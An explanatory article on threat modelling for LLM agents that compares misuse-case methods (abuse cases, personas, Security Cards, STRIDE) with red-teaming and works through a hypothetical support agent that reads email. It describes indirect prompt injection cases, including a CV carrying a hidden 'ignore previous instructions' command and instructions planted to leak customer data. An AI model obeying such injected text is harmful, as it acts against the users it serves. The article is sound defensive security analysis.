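# Misuse-case elicitation and ad hoc red-teaming as ways to find threats to LLM agents

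## What is a misuse case, and what is new about LLM agents?

A misuse case is a structured description of an interaction with a system that harms one of the system's stakeholders. Software engineers write misuse cases to work out what a planned system must prevent, often before any part of it exists. In red-teaming, people attack a system that is already running and report what they managed to do. Both practices can help find threats to LLM agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that choose and call software tools over several steps to complete a task. These agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and many can also send messages or change files.

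### Use cases and misuse cases

The misuse case derives from the use case, a description of one complete interaction between a system and someone or something outside it. McDermott and Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, illustrate the use case with a cash machine. A customer inserts a card, types a PIN, asks for a balance, reads it and takes the card back. The description also covers what happens when something goes wrong, such as the machine keeping the card after a third wrong PIN. The customer is a role rather than a particular person, because the description has to hold for every balance inquiry. Requirements engineers call such a role an actor, and a printer or another computer system can also be one.

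*Misuse Cases* (Alexander, 2003) illustrates the idea with car theft. The driver's use case is to drive the car, and the thief's misuse case is to steal it. The designers respond with a lock. The thief may then break in and short the ignition, so the designers consider a key that transmits a digital code. This continues as long as more protection is worth its cost. The designers can work through all of this on paper before building a car.

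McDermott and Fox introduced the idea in 1999 as the "abuse case", a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors whose results harm the system, an actor or a stakeholder. Soon afterwards, Sindre and Opdahl proposed the "misuse case" as the inverse of a use case, a sequence of actions that the system should not allow and that ends in loss for the organisation or a stakeholder. They then worked out how to describe one in text in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. The two terms are close enough that "misuse case" can stand for both. The actor who carries out a misuse case is a "misuser", whether or not that actor is a user of the system.

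A misuse case is complete only if it includes harm. McDermott and Fox give the example of an outsider who obtains a session key, the temporary secret that protects a conversation between two computers. This is not yet an abuse case because nobody has been harmed, but it becomes one if the outsider posts the key on a public website. A misuse case therefore includes more than a technical weakness, which is a fault in the system. It also identifies who exploits the fault and who suffers for it.

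Sindre and Opdahl wanted misuse cases written down early because customers seldom state security requirements directly but do have concerns about what should not happen. A misuse case records such a concern and leaves the countermeasure to the designers. In their example of an online shop, a crook steals card details, obtains the operator's password or floods the shop with traffic. Flooding requires no break-in, since the crook can do it with the functions that the shop offers to every customer. Sindre and Opdahl remark that many threats work largely through a system's normal functions, and this pattern becomes central with LLM agents.

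### The other meaning of "misuse"

AI policy uses the word "misuse" in a narrower sense, which can cause confusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The paper distinguishes this from misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent), mistakes (the system causes harm without knowing it) and structural risks (harm arises among many agents, with no single one at fault). NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a notice of draft voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, also uses "misuse" in this policy sense.

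In the policy sense of misuse, the user is the adversary and the model is the instrument, as when someone asks a chatbot for help making a weapon. In a misuse case, the adversary can be anyone, and the user may well be the victim. For example, an attacker might send an email that causes another person's assistant to forward private invoices. This is a textbook misuse case, but it is not misuse under the wording of the DeepMind definition, because the assistant's user gave no harmful instruction.

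The remedies therefore differ. To counter misuse by users, Google DeepMind evaluates whether a model has the capability to cause harm and, if so, adds security and deployment mitigations. Forwarding the invoices requires no dangerous capability, only the ability to read and send email, so the remedy is to change how the developer has put the system together.

### Threat models, agents and tools

A threat model states what a defender assumes about an attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists its parts: who the adversary is, what they want, what they can access, and what the system assumes it can trust. Security researchers usually grade access by how much of the model the adversary can see. In a black-box attack, the adversary can only send queries and observe outputs, while a white-box attack requires access to the model's internal parameters.

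This grading is too coarse for agents, which work in a loop. The model receives a task and selects an action, usually a call to a tool such as a web search, a file reader, a command line or an email client. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, the model reads it, and the next round begins. Each round can bring in new text from outside. Shahriar and colleagues therefore add capabilities that don't involve access to the model itself: an adversary may publish content that the agent will retrieve, write to the agent's memory, control a tool that the agent calls, or send it messages from another agent.

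Much of what enters in this way is untrusted input, meaning text from someone who has no authority to instruct the agent. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in such text so that the agent acts for the text's author. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could leave instructions where a language model was likely to find them, whereas researchers had previously assumed that the attacker would type into the model. The attacker can put the instructions on a web page, in invisible text if need be, or in a public code repository, and wait for the model to retrieve them. The attacker can also send them more directly by email, or trick users into pasting them in.

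### Why injected text can take effect

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The system would be an agent if the developer also gave it tools for opening files and booking interviews.

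1. The developer's software begins a sequence of text with standing instructions: score each CV against the requirements and book interviews with suitable candidates.
2. The recruiter's request joins the sequence. The model responds with a call to the tool that opens a CV.
3. The software opens the file and appends its contents to the sequence. The candidate's hidden sentence now stands in the same stream as the developer's instructions.
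4. The model computes the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything in the stream. The same computation runs over the developer's sentences and the candidate's.
5. If the resulting tokens form a call to the booking tool, the software executes it. From the tool's side this is a valid request from an agent with permission to make it.

No separate component checks which parts of the text the model may treat as instructions. Developers do label the parts. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that current models divide the stream into roles, such as the system's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. The label for tool output marks text that the model should take into account but never obey. However, these labels are themselves part of the stream, so they influence the computation but do not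 isolate any of the text.

Ye and colleagues measured how much role labels determine the role a model assigns to a passage. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to read the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in one open model, gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent under the correct labels, 83 per cent without labels, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was labelled as user text, so style had more effect than the label. The combination that matters most for agents is text that sounds like a user's request but is labelled as tool output. In three of the models they tested, such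 text still registered as user text at 79 to 88 per cent.

These figures describe internal representations, and the gardening case is a single conversation, so they do not imply that every injected command succeeds. Models often ignore injected commands, and Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons. The model may recognize the text as tool output and therefore treat it as data, in which case the wording of the command should not matter. Or the command may resemble attacks from the model's training, in which case a reworded version may succeed. A tester cannot tell from a failed attack alone which reason applies.

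In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a website's search field, and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate so that the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. David C sees no equivalent for language models. Detecting injections, marking external text as data and training models to prioritise genuine instructions all reduce the risk, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data. He thinks there may never be a full remedy.

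### What this changes for a threat model

A conventional analysis of the recruitment system would look for people who could log in without permission or exceed the rights of their account. The candidate does neither; he has no account and only submits a CV, as the employer asked. The list of possible misusers therefore has to include everyone whose text can reach the agent. For an agent that browses the web, that includes anyone who can publish a page. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* lists mapping the points where untrusted data enters as its first step for getting started.

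The harm also comes about through legitimate means. Security specialists call a component with many privileges a confused deputy when it makes a request on behalf of an attacker with few. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because, in his view, it cannot be repaired the way a conventional confused deputy can. Checking whether the agent has permission for an action therefore gives little protection, because it does. The agent's tools limit the damage an attacker can do, and David C advises designers to assume the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to those tools. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. An agent that reads applicants' CVs could then do only what an applicant may do. This limits the harm considerably,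 but it also removes much of the reason for giving the agent a booking tool.

The analyst therefore treats excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) as part of the threat. The same hidden sentence is more serious in a system that can write to every applicant than in one that only produces scores, where it is a nuisance.

### Timing and structure

There are two broad ways to find such threats. In structured elicitation, analysts follow a fixed procedure to derive threats from assets, actors, motives or a model of the system, before or during design. In ad hoc red-teaming, testers attack a running system without a written threat model that specifies who attacks, why and through which channel. The two methods differ in timing and in structure, and comparisons easily confuse these differences, although neither implies the other.

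| | Before there is anything to attack | On a running system |
|---|---|---|
| **With a fixed procedure** | Analysts derive misuse cases from actors and their motives | Testers attack in the role of a specified attacker, with a set goal and channel |
| **Without one** | Colleagues collect ideas about what could go wrong | Testers try whatever occurs to them |

Red-teaming can therefore be as structured as any design method. Alexander observes that any scenario can lead to a test case, so a misuse case written during design can later guide an attack on the finished product. Structured work also continues after the system goes live, since Microsoft recommends that teams apply threat modelling early and revisit it often. If analysts with misuse cases find more threats than ad hoc testers, the reason may be their earlier start, their written list of actors, or both. Separating the two effects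 requires a comparison that holds one of them constant.

A misuse case written during design can prevent a mistake before it is built into the agent, but it remains a conjecture until someone tries the attack. A successful attack on a running agent shows that the threat is real, at least for the model and configuration tested. A failed attack is weaker evidence of security than it would be for conventional software because, as Microsoft notes, a generative system can produce different outputs from the same input.

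### Coverage and precision

Studies of threat-finding methods often use two measures. Coverage, or recall, is the share of a reference list of real threats that a method finds. Precision is the share of reported threats that are valid.

Suppose experts have compiled a reference list of 20 threats to an agent. One team reports 16 threats. Reviewers accept 12 as valid, and 10 of those are on the list. The team's coverage is 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent, and its precision is 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent. Another team reports 40 threats, of which 16 are valid and all 16 are on the list. It reaches 80 per cent coverage at 40 per cent precision, and someone has to sift out the 24 false reports. Which result is better depends on how much work the sifting takes and how bad it would be to miss a threat.

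Coverage also depends on the experts' reference list, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without it. The team with 16 reports found two valid threats that the experts had overlooked. If the experts add them, the list grows to 22 and that team's coverage rises to 12 out of 22, or 55 per cent, while the other team's falls to 73 per cent, even though neither team's findings have changed.

Studies of red-teaming more often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends on which of these is counted. Testers who make ten attempts in each of ten scenarios might succeed 30 times in all and at least once in eight scenarios. Their success rate would then be 30 per cent by attempt or 80 per cent by scenario, and both figures would be correct. If all ten scenarios are variants of one threat on the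 original list of 20, their coverage is 5 per cent.

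## How are actors, motives and misuse cases derived before design?

An analyst can derive misuse cases from the things worth protecting, the people who might attack, a deck of prompt cards or a drawing of the system. Researchers developed a separate procedure for each starting point, all for conventional systems such as online shops and hospital records. Every procedure requires some knowledge of the system, but they differ in how much they require, and therefore in how early a team can usefully start.

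### From assets to security requirements

By 2005 Sindre and Opdahl had developed misuse cases into a five-step procedure that starts from a planned system's use cases and ends with a list of security requirements.

1. They identify the critical assets, such as customers' card details.
2. They define security goals for each asset, for example that card details stay confidential.
3. They look for threats to each goal by asking who might want to cause harm, and write the threats down as misuse cases.
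4. They assess the risk that each threat poses.
5. They define requirements to deal with those risks.

In step 4, the analysts move from misuse cases to conventional risk assessment. Røstad's *An extended misuse case notation* gives the usual formula, risk equals probability times consequence. A threat with a 10% chance of occurring in a year and a loss of €50,000 scores €5,000, the same as a threat with a 1% chance and a loss of €500,000. A misuse case doesn't supply the probability or the loss, so the ranking of threats depends on how well both are estimated.

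Sindre and Opdahl also recommend an order for writing the cases. Analysts begin with the ordinary actors and the services they want, leaving security aside, because "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". They then add the main misusers and the likely threats, naming the misusers as precisely as possible. A company that fears sabotage by a rival should call the misuser "competitor", because the motive is clear from that name. Finally, the analysts check which of the system's normal functions each misuse case uses.

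The analysts leave the defences to the designers, but they can already estimate how much a feature would cost to secure. Suppose users ask for a convenient but inessential function. It is cheap to build, but it allows a dangerous misuse case that only an expensive mechanism can prevent. The cost of the function includes that mechanism, so the team may decide to drop the function. The same calculation applies to an inessential tool for an LLM agent.

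### The textual template

A misuse case can start as a name and a brief summary. The full template has about twenty fields, several of them taken from templates for ordinary use cases. One of these, the basic path, lists the usual sequence of steps, which in a misuse case ends in success for the misuser and failure for the system's owners. The table shows the fields that matter most for security, with Sindre and Opdahl's entries for a crook who obtains the operator's password in an online shop.

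| Field | What the analyst writes | Entry for the stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Conditions that the system itself can ensure | The operator's account has extended authority and accepts logins over the network |
| Assumptions | Conditions that the system cannot guarantee | The operator does log in over the network |
| Misuser profile | Skill, access and intent | Highly skilled, possibly a host administrator with criminal intent |
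| Stakeholders and threats | Who stands to lose what | The shop loses turnover and trust; customers lose privacy and possibly money |
| Related business rules | Rules with a bearing on the misuse | The operator has full privileges on the shop's system, its computer and the local network hosts |
| Worst-case threat | The outcome if the misuse succeeds | The crook keeps the operator's authority indefinitely and nobody catches her |
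| Capture guarantee | The outcome if the defence works | The crook never gets the operator's authority |

Designers can prevent a misuse case by making any one of its preconditions or assumptions false. For example, a crook who relies on logging in as the operator over the network will fail if the shop stops accepting such logins. Business rules can also make a misuse case more harmful. In this example, the rule gives the operator power over other computers on the local network, so a stolen password does more damage than it would if the operator had only the access needed for the shop's work.

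Two further fields describe how the attacker and the defenders might respond to each other. Extension points are optional actions for the misuser, such as a way around an obstacle. Capture points, called mitigation points in the later version of the template, are places where the organisation could prevent or detect the misuse, together with known or suggested ways of doing so. Analysts list these options without choosing among them. The list remains useful after release. If a team considered an attack unlikely and chose a cheap, weak defence, and someone later publishes instructions for the attack, the maintainers can look up the misuse case, find the parts of the design that depend on it and see which stronger defences the team had considered.

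### Threats, mitigations and insiders

Misuse cases also appear in diagrams, next to the use cases and in inverted colours. In Sindre and Opdahl's original notation, a use case "prevents" or "detects" a misuse case. They later adopted two of the relations Alexander proposed, so a misuse case now "threatens" a use case, and a use case "mitigates" a misuse case. In Røstad's example, a user stores private information, an attacker's theft threatens that use case, and encryption mitigates the theft. Røstad prefers the word "mitigates" because a countermeasure rarely eliminates a threat.

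Even with these relations, the notation was too coarse for the hospital records Røstad was working on. Staff normally see only the records of patients registered on their ward. In an emergency nobody has time to register the patient, so the system lets staff override the restriction, and the override has to work at all times. The override is a legitimate function, but employees can also use it to snoop. The original notation had no separate symbol for an attacker inside the organisation and no way to mark the function that makes the attack possible.

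Røstad therefore adds two elements, the insider and the vulnerability. An insider is a misuser who belongs to an authorised group, such as the system's users, the organisation's employees or the development team. A vulnerability is a weakness that misusers may exploit, and a new relation, "exploits", connects the threat to it. In the hospital diagram, an insider who reads records without authorisation exploits the emergency override. Auditing and awareness training mitigate this threat without removing the override.

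Analysts first identify the actors and use cases, then the potential outside attackers, then the potential insiders. They ask what each misuser would want to achieve and check each use case for functions that would help. They then add countermeasures and revise the whole model as needed. Røstad advises them to list as many attackers as possible at first and eliminate unlikely ones during the risk analysis. The resulting diagram is an overview. For the details, Røstad recommends attack trees, which have the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it in the branches.

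### Abuse cases and actual harm

McDermott and Fox's abuse cases contain more about the attacker and less about countermeasures. A use case is complete once it describes a coherent transaction, but an attacker can complete such a transaction without harming anyone. An abuse case therefore has to continue until harm occurs, as the session-key example showed.

Analysts then have to state the harm in terms the system's users understand, so customers can judge whether they care about it. They can leave out attempts that fail. McDermott and Fox's example is an internet-based laboratory in their own department, where students practise attacks and defences. They describe how an outsider breaks in to read the exercises, and omit the variant in which he fails to get in, because it involves no harm.

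An abuse case also states which privileges the attacker abuses. Someone with total control of a machine can cause any harm, so an analysis that always assumed total control would overlook the simple attacks. McDermott and Fox describe a range, from the smallest abuse of privilege that is enough to cause the harm to the largest they intend to deal with. For the outsider in the laboratory, the range runs from controlling one student's session once to installing modified system utilities with administrator rights.

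The procedure stays one step behind the use cases:

1. For every ordinary actor who might do harm, the analysts add a separate malicious one. The laboratory's Student thus acquires a counterpart named Malicious Student. They then add outsiders, whom they distinguish mainly by skills and resources.
2. They name the abuse cases of each actor.
3. They define each abuse case once they know enough about the system's components. The definition covers a family of interactions, since nobody knows yet where the flaws will be.
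4. They check the level of detail. Two password thefts that differ only in the type of command line are usually one abuse case.
5. They check with users and customers that every case ends in harm, that it includes the version with the least privilege and that no critical case is missing.

For the laboratory, this produced three actors and eight abuse cases. Each actor's description covers resources, skills and long-term objectives. The "Script Kiddie" works alone with other people's tools and spends about 24 hours on a target. The "Nazgul" has superior skills and an organisation's budget, and may spend up to 90 days. These times are assumptions, but they let designers judge a defence against a particular opponent. For example, a 40-bit encryption key might be enough against the Script Kiddie but useless against the Nazgul.

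Testers can use the same descriptions later. McDermott and Fox propose forming a test team with the skills and resources of a given actor and having it attack the finished system, which is red-teaming with a written threat model.

### Persona non grata

A persona non grata is a fuller portrait of an attacker, from which analysts derive misuse cases. Researchers at DePaul University adapted the idea from interface design, where designers invent a detailed user, such as a retired accountant who likes technology only when it doesn't get in his way. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, a presentation for the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out four questions:

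1. **Motivations.** What drives the attacker? It could be money, revenge, recognition or amusement.
2. **Goals.** What does the attacker want to do, and how does he or she plan to get away with it?
3. **Skills.** What can the attacker do, and what other assets are available, such as access to infrastructure or to people with the right skills?
4. **Misuse cases.** Through which misuse cases can the attacker reach these goals?

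Mead's example is Mike, who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a municipality as a contractor. After leaving that job, he applied to work for the municipality and was turned down, and he now wants to get even with it and his former employer. His goal is to leak raw sewage into parks and rivers and make it look like a malfunction, so that the public turns against both. He knows the control computers, their programs and the radio protocols, and he has access to specialised equipment. From this, Mead derives four misuse cases: Mike steals a control computer and radio equipment from his former employer; uses the computer to set up a fake pumping control station; gains remote access to the control system and disables the alarms at the pumping stations; and sends radio commands that make the stations release sewage.

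Because Mike wants the leaks to look accidental, he has a reason to disable the alarms. An analyst who considered only what the pumps can do, and not Mike's motive, might have missed that step. However, Mead based Mike on Vitek Boden, whom a court convicted over sewage releases in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, in 2000, so the example is not an independent test of the method. It shows how the four answers fit together, but not that analysts would have thought of the attack beforehand.

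When many people write personas for the same system, the results overlap. In an SEI exercise on drones, the attackers included a vengeful engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, an angry activist and a famous hacker seeking recognition, and the common target was the lead drone of a group. Mead describes how to merge the personas. Analysts identify domain-specific concepts and attack targets, draw the attack mechanisms in one picture, combine individual threats into new personas and check for redundancy.

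### Security Cards and the hybrid method

A team that writes personas has to think of the attackers first. Security Cards, from the University of Washington, are a deck of 42 cards meant to help with this. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018), in *Threat Modeling*, describe them as a brainstorming technique more than a formal method. The participants need only a rough idea of the system, and they end up with a broad collection of possible attacks. The deck has four dimensions:

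| Dimension | Cards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human impact | 9 | Personal data, emotional well-being, the biosphere |
| Adversary's motivations | 13 | Money, malice or revenge, curiosity or boredom |
| Adversary's resources | 11 | Inside knowledge, time, impunity |
| Adversary's methods | 9 | Indirect attack, manipulation or coercion, attack cover-up |

Participants can combine cards from different dimensions. For example, "curiosity or boredom", "inside knowledge", "indirect attack" and "personal data" might suggest a bored employee who knows which shared documents a colleague's AI assistant reads and plants an instruction in one to collect private messages. Each dimension also includes a category for the unusual, so participants can discuss motives and methods that aren't listed in the deck.

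In 2018 the SEI combined the cards with personas in its Hybrid Threat Modeling Method. Its earlier trials had suggested that cards led teams to more varied threats and personas to narrower but more consistent ones. Mead gives the following steps:

1. The team chooses the system, agrees on definitions, states the business goal, the assets and the security goals, and gathers whatever documents exist.
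2. Users or purchasers, developers and security experts read cards from all four dimensions and sort them by relevance and risk. They record which assets an attack could affect, who might attack and why, and by what means. They exclude nothing at this point, even if it seems unlikely or illogical.
3. The team removes personas who are unlikely or for whom it found no realistic way to attack. It then lists the misuse cases of those who remain.
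4. It summarises each threat by actor, purpose, target, method of attack and result.
5. It carries out a formal risk assessment.

Participants use the cards to widen the search in step 2 and the personas to narrow it in step 3. Before pruning anything, they check whether each attack method has a persona who could use it, and add one if it doesn't. Otherwise, they might discard an unusual attack only because nobody had thought of the right attacker.

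The pruning depends on the team's sense of what is plausible, and removing a persona by mistake also removes all of its misuse cases. McDermott and Fox urge caution in discarding abuse cases as unlikely. With LLM agents, lack of skill is rarely a reason to remove a persona, because planting an instruction in a web page or an email may require little more than the ability to write a sentence. A team would have to prune by motive or by access to the sources the agent reads instead.

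The SEI set out to design a method with no false positives, no overlooked threats and the same results whoever applies it. When Shevchenko and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2018, the SEI had applied the method to a single scenario, a system combining software with physical equipment.

### STRIDE: starting from the architecture

STRIDE, named for the initials of its six threat categories, begins with a drawing of the system rather than a set of attackers. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented it in 1999, and Microsoft adopted it in 2002. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen divide the work into four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*.

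To draw the data flow diagram, the analysts start with a context diagram that shows the system, its users and any third parties. They then refine it into a diagram with four types of element: external entities (such as users), processes (active software components), data stores (such as databases) and the data flows between them. One level of refinement is often enough. They also write down their security assumptions, for instance that users must log in or that an attacker can listen to a connection.

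**Map the elements to categories.** The type of an element determines which categories the analysts have to consider, as the table shows.

| Category | What the attacker does | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another person or program | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without authority | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
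| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Information disclosure | Obtains information without authority | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service | Makes a resource unavailable to its users | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains access that the system should refuse | – | Yes | – | – |

To elicit threats, the analysts consult a tree-shaped checklist of concrete threats for each combination of element and category. The standard reference book contains twelve such trees, some of which refer to others. For example, the tree for tampering with a data flow refers to the one for spoofing. The analysts discard any threats that their assumptions rule out.

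STRIDE has no set format for documenting threats. Scandariato and colleagues used Sindre and Opdahl's misuse case template, so the output of a STRIDE analysis can be a set of misuse cases.

The work grows quickly with the size of the diagram. Two external entities, two processes, one data store and five data flows give 4 + 12 + 3 + 15 = 34 combinations, each of which may lead to several threats. But the analysts don't depend on inspiration, since they can use the table to see where to look next. Mead compares the style to a cookbook.

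An analyst can complete the first three steps without asking why anyone would attack. An analyst applying STRIDE to the sewage system would find false radio commands by considering spoofing and tampering, whoever sends the commands. The analyst would be less likely to find the theft of a control computer from a contractor's premises, because the diagram would probably not include those premises. Shevchenko and colleagues add that a data flow diagram cannot represent architectural decisions about security, so it is a poor basis for the analysis on its own.

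### How early can a team begin?

Misuse cases need only use cases as technical input, so analysts can write them before anyone has decided how to build the system. Sindre and Opdahl (2008), in *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats*, describe the technique as one for planned systems. They argue for starting early because the team then has the widest choice of remedies. The best solution to a security problem is often outside the software, in physical protection or in how an organisation works, and teams that leave security to the designers and programmers easily overlook it.

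Scandariato and colleagues argue that early elicitation works best as soon as an initial architecture exists. They accept that some analysis is possible earlier. For example, an analyst can start with "customers' card details" and derive the threat of theft and the goal of preventing it. But turning that goal into requirements for particular functions requires knowing where the data are, which component handles them and how they travel. Centralised data face different threats from distributed data, and a connection over a public network creates additional problems. They ask only for a sketch of the system's overall organisation, which they think will usually be available because engineers develop requirements and architecture in parallel, with each influencing the other.

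Their study allows a small before-and-after comparison on a newspaper's digital publishing system, which is a conventional distributed system. Four teams of four master's students wrote requirements for authentication (establishing who someone is) and authorisation (deciding what that person may do). They then added basic controls, analysed the extended system with STRIDE and wrote requirements again.

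In the first round, all the teams neglected authentication, even though the researchers had asked for it. They wrote rules for customers and advertisers but never said how the system would establish that someone was a customer. No team restricted the deletion of information or considered that a faulty function might let someone get around the rules. After the STRIDE analysis, the requirements included hard-to-guess passwords, secure channels, expiring sessions and login monitoring. The teams also wanted the system to prove its identity to customers, to protect them from scams. But some of the new requirements were too technical. They referred to data stores instead of information, or specified input validation, which is close to a design decision.

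This is weak evidence for waiting. The students were working on the same system for the second time, and had used a different framework, not misuse cases, in the first round. STRIDE's checklists may also have contributed as much to the improvement as the architecture did. Scandariato and colleagues call the observations preliminary.

Dashti and Radomirović (2018), in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, defend deriving misuse cases before design but limit which ones belong at that stage. They object to "orphan" misuse cases, which make no use of the planned system's functions. Command injection is one of their examples. It threatens almost any program and depends on an implementation that does not exist yet, and an analyst can copy it from a public list without thinking about the system. Kidnapping the administrator is also an orphan, since it does not use the system's functions either.

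Their example of a misuse case that avoids this fault involves a political party's website. The registration form rejects an email address that already has an account. An adversary enters a public figure's address, sees the error message and concludes that this person probably sympathises with the party. The designers could instead send a message to the address in every case, so that only its owner learns whether an account exists. But the adversary could then use the form to send unwanted mail to strangers, so the designers would also need to limit the number of messages per address.

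The example counts against a strict version of the argument for waiting. We can identify the threat's victim and the specific function it leads to without knowing where the party stores its accounts.

Dashti and Radomirović conclude that analysts should start from a use case and work out how someone could misuse it. Starting from an adversary, they argue, raises so many possibilities that the analysis stalls. This conflicts with the persona approach. Analysts who follow the rule would include Mike's commands to release sewage, which use a normal function of the system, but would leave out his theft of a computer from his former employer, which is an orphan, a misuse case with no related use case. Dashti and Radomirović accept such omissions and leave flaws in the code to testing and code inspection. As evidence for their rule, they offer an observation from their own lectures, where students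 stopped reciting the names of attacks once every misuse case had to include a use case.

Programmers can deal with command injection when they write the code, but David C saw no equivalent remedy for prompt injection. If a stranger's email causes an agent to act against its user, the attack works through the agent's normal function of reading email, and it threatens any implementation that passes the text to a language model. Analysts can therefore write this misuse case as soon as someone proposes the agent.

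The remaining dispute is over how much detail to expect from an early round. McDermott and Fox name abuse cases early but postpone their full definition, partly because changes to the architecture can make detailed descriptions obsolete. Sindre and Opdahl suggest repeating the analysis once the team has provisionally chosen its defences, to test them on paper. A team with only use cases can still drop a dangerous feature with almost no rework, though it cannot say which component or connection an attacker would target. Once the team has a sketch of the architecture, it can check each element in turn, but by then it has begun to plan around the features. It will also check only the elements that appear in the sketch.

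## What does the procedure yield for an agent that reads email?

The example in this section is hypothetical, and nobody has run the tests. An online shop for kitchen appliances plans an LLM agent for its support department. The agent will read customers' emails and an internal wiki. It will have four tools, for searching documents, reading customer records, sending email and issuing refunds of up to €40. The team has sketched the architecture but has not yet connected any of the tools.

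### Use cases and assets

The agent has four use cases. It uses the wiki to answer questions about products and returns. It tells customers where their orders are, even if they write from a new email address. It refunds small amounts for late or damaged deliveries, and it emails difficult cases to a colleague. Each run starts when a customer's email arrives.

The obvious assets are the customers' addresses and order histories, the supplier prices in the wiki and the refund money. Microsoft advises teams to also include less tangible assets, such as users' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. The shop's email address is one of these. Customers believe messages sent from it, so it would be useful to a fraudster.

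Microsoft also recommends asking which actions the system should never take. The team lists two, revealing one customer's data to another and paying a refund into an account other than the one used to pay for the order.

### Sixteen pairs

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Lecture slides from UT Austin apply the same distinction to agents that write code. They also cite EchoLeak, a real case in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files.

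The support agent's sinks are its four tools, and its sources are the four channels through which text reaches the model. The first two are emails from outside the company and wiki pages from inside it. The third is customer records, which contain free text such as the delivery notes that customers type into a web form. The fourth consists of tool descriptions and any tool results, such as confirmations and error messages, that aren't wiki pages or customer records.

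Pairing each channel with each tool gives 16 combinations. The table lists what someone who controls the text in a channel might gain from each tool. The team decides to pursue the pairs in bold.

| Text arrives in | Search documents | Read customer records | Send email | Issue refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Find internal pages that have nothing to do with the question | **Open another customer's record** | **Send internal information to an outsider** | **Get money for a false complaint** |
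| Wiki page | Lead the agent to further planted pages | **Open records that the case does not require** | **Send data out, or put a false link in a reply** | Pay refunds to an accomplice |
| Customer record | Little | Lead from one record to another | Change what the agent writes about an order | **Get money through a note left earlier** |
| Other tool results | Little | Open more records than necessary | **Pass data to the supplier of the email tool** | Make the agent repeat a refund |

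The pairs are only a starting point, because two of the tools just bring text to the model. An outsider gains nothing when the agent opens another customer's record unless the agent then sends him the contents. The team therefore follows each channel through one reading tool and then one acting tool, which adds 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 chains. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, a guide based on his own security reviews, Schneider (2026) recommends tracing every entry point through the system this way. He argues that in an attack like EchoLeak each component works as designed, so reviewing components one at a time may find nothing wrong.

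Schneider also checks each type of session for three properties that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent can see private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. The support agent has all three in almost every run. Schneider's remedy is to remove one. Since the agent's job is to read strangers' emails, the team has to restrict either its access to private data or its outgoing messages.

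### Five misusers

For each promising pair, the team asks who can write to the channel, what that person wants and what the tool would give them. Schneider suggests putting the answer in one sentence that names a persona, a goal and the impact, in the format product teams use for ordinary requirements. An example is "As a dishonest customer, I want a refund for a delivery that arrived intact, so that I pay less." If nobody can think of a persona, he considers it "usually not a threat, just a worry". The team ends up with five misusers.

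| Misuser | Writes to | Wants | Would get from the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | Email | Addresses for a fraud | Customer records, sent by email |
| Dishonest customer | Email and their own record | Money | Undeserved refunds |
| Contractor with wiki rights | Wiki | Customer data to sell | Records from many runs |
| Supplier of the email tool, or an intruder in its systems | Tool descriptions and results | Customer data | Records that the agent adds to messages |
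| Prankster | Email | Attention | An embarrassing reply to publish |

The dishonest customer may not need an injection, since a plausible lie could be enough. OpenAI compares an agent in this position to a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to sometimes mislead the worker, so it uses software to limit how much the worker can give out.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the prankster's attack under the name "screenshot attack". A user gets a shop's chatbot to write something funny or disparaging about the company and publishes the result. No data leaves the shop, and the only tool the prankster needs is the one that sends replies.

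The tool supplier is easy to overlook because the team chose the tool. Schneider points out that a supplier can change a tool's description after the customer has approved it. The shop can store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the approved description and compare the current description against it before every call. This check doesn't detect a change in what the tool does if the description stays the same.

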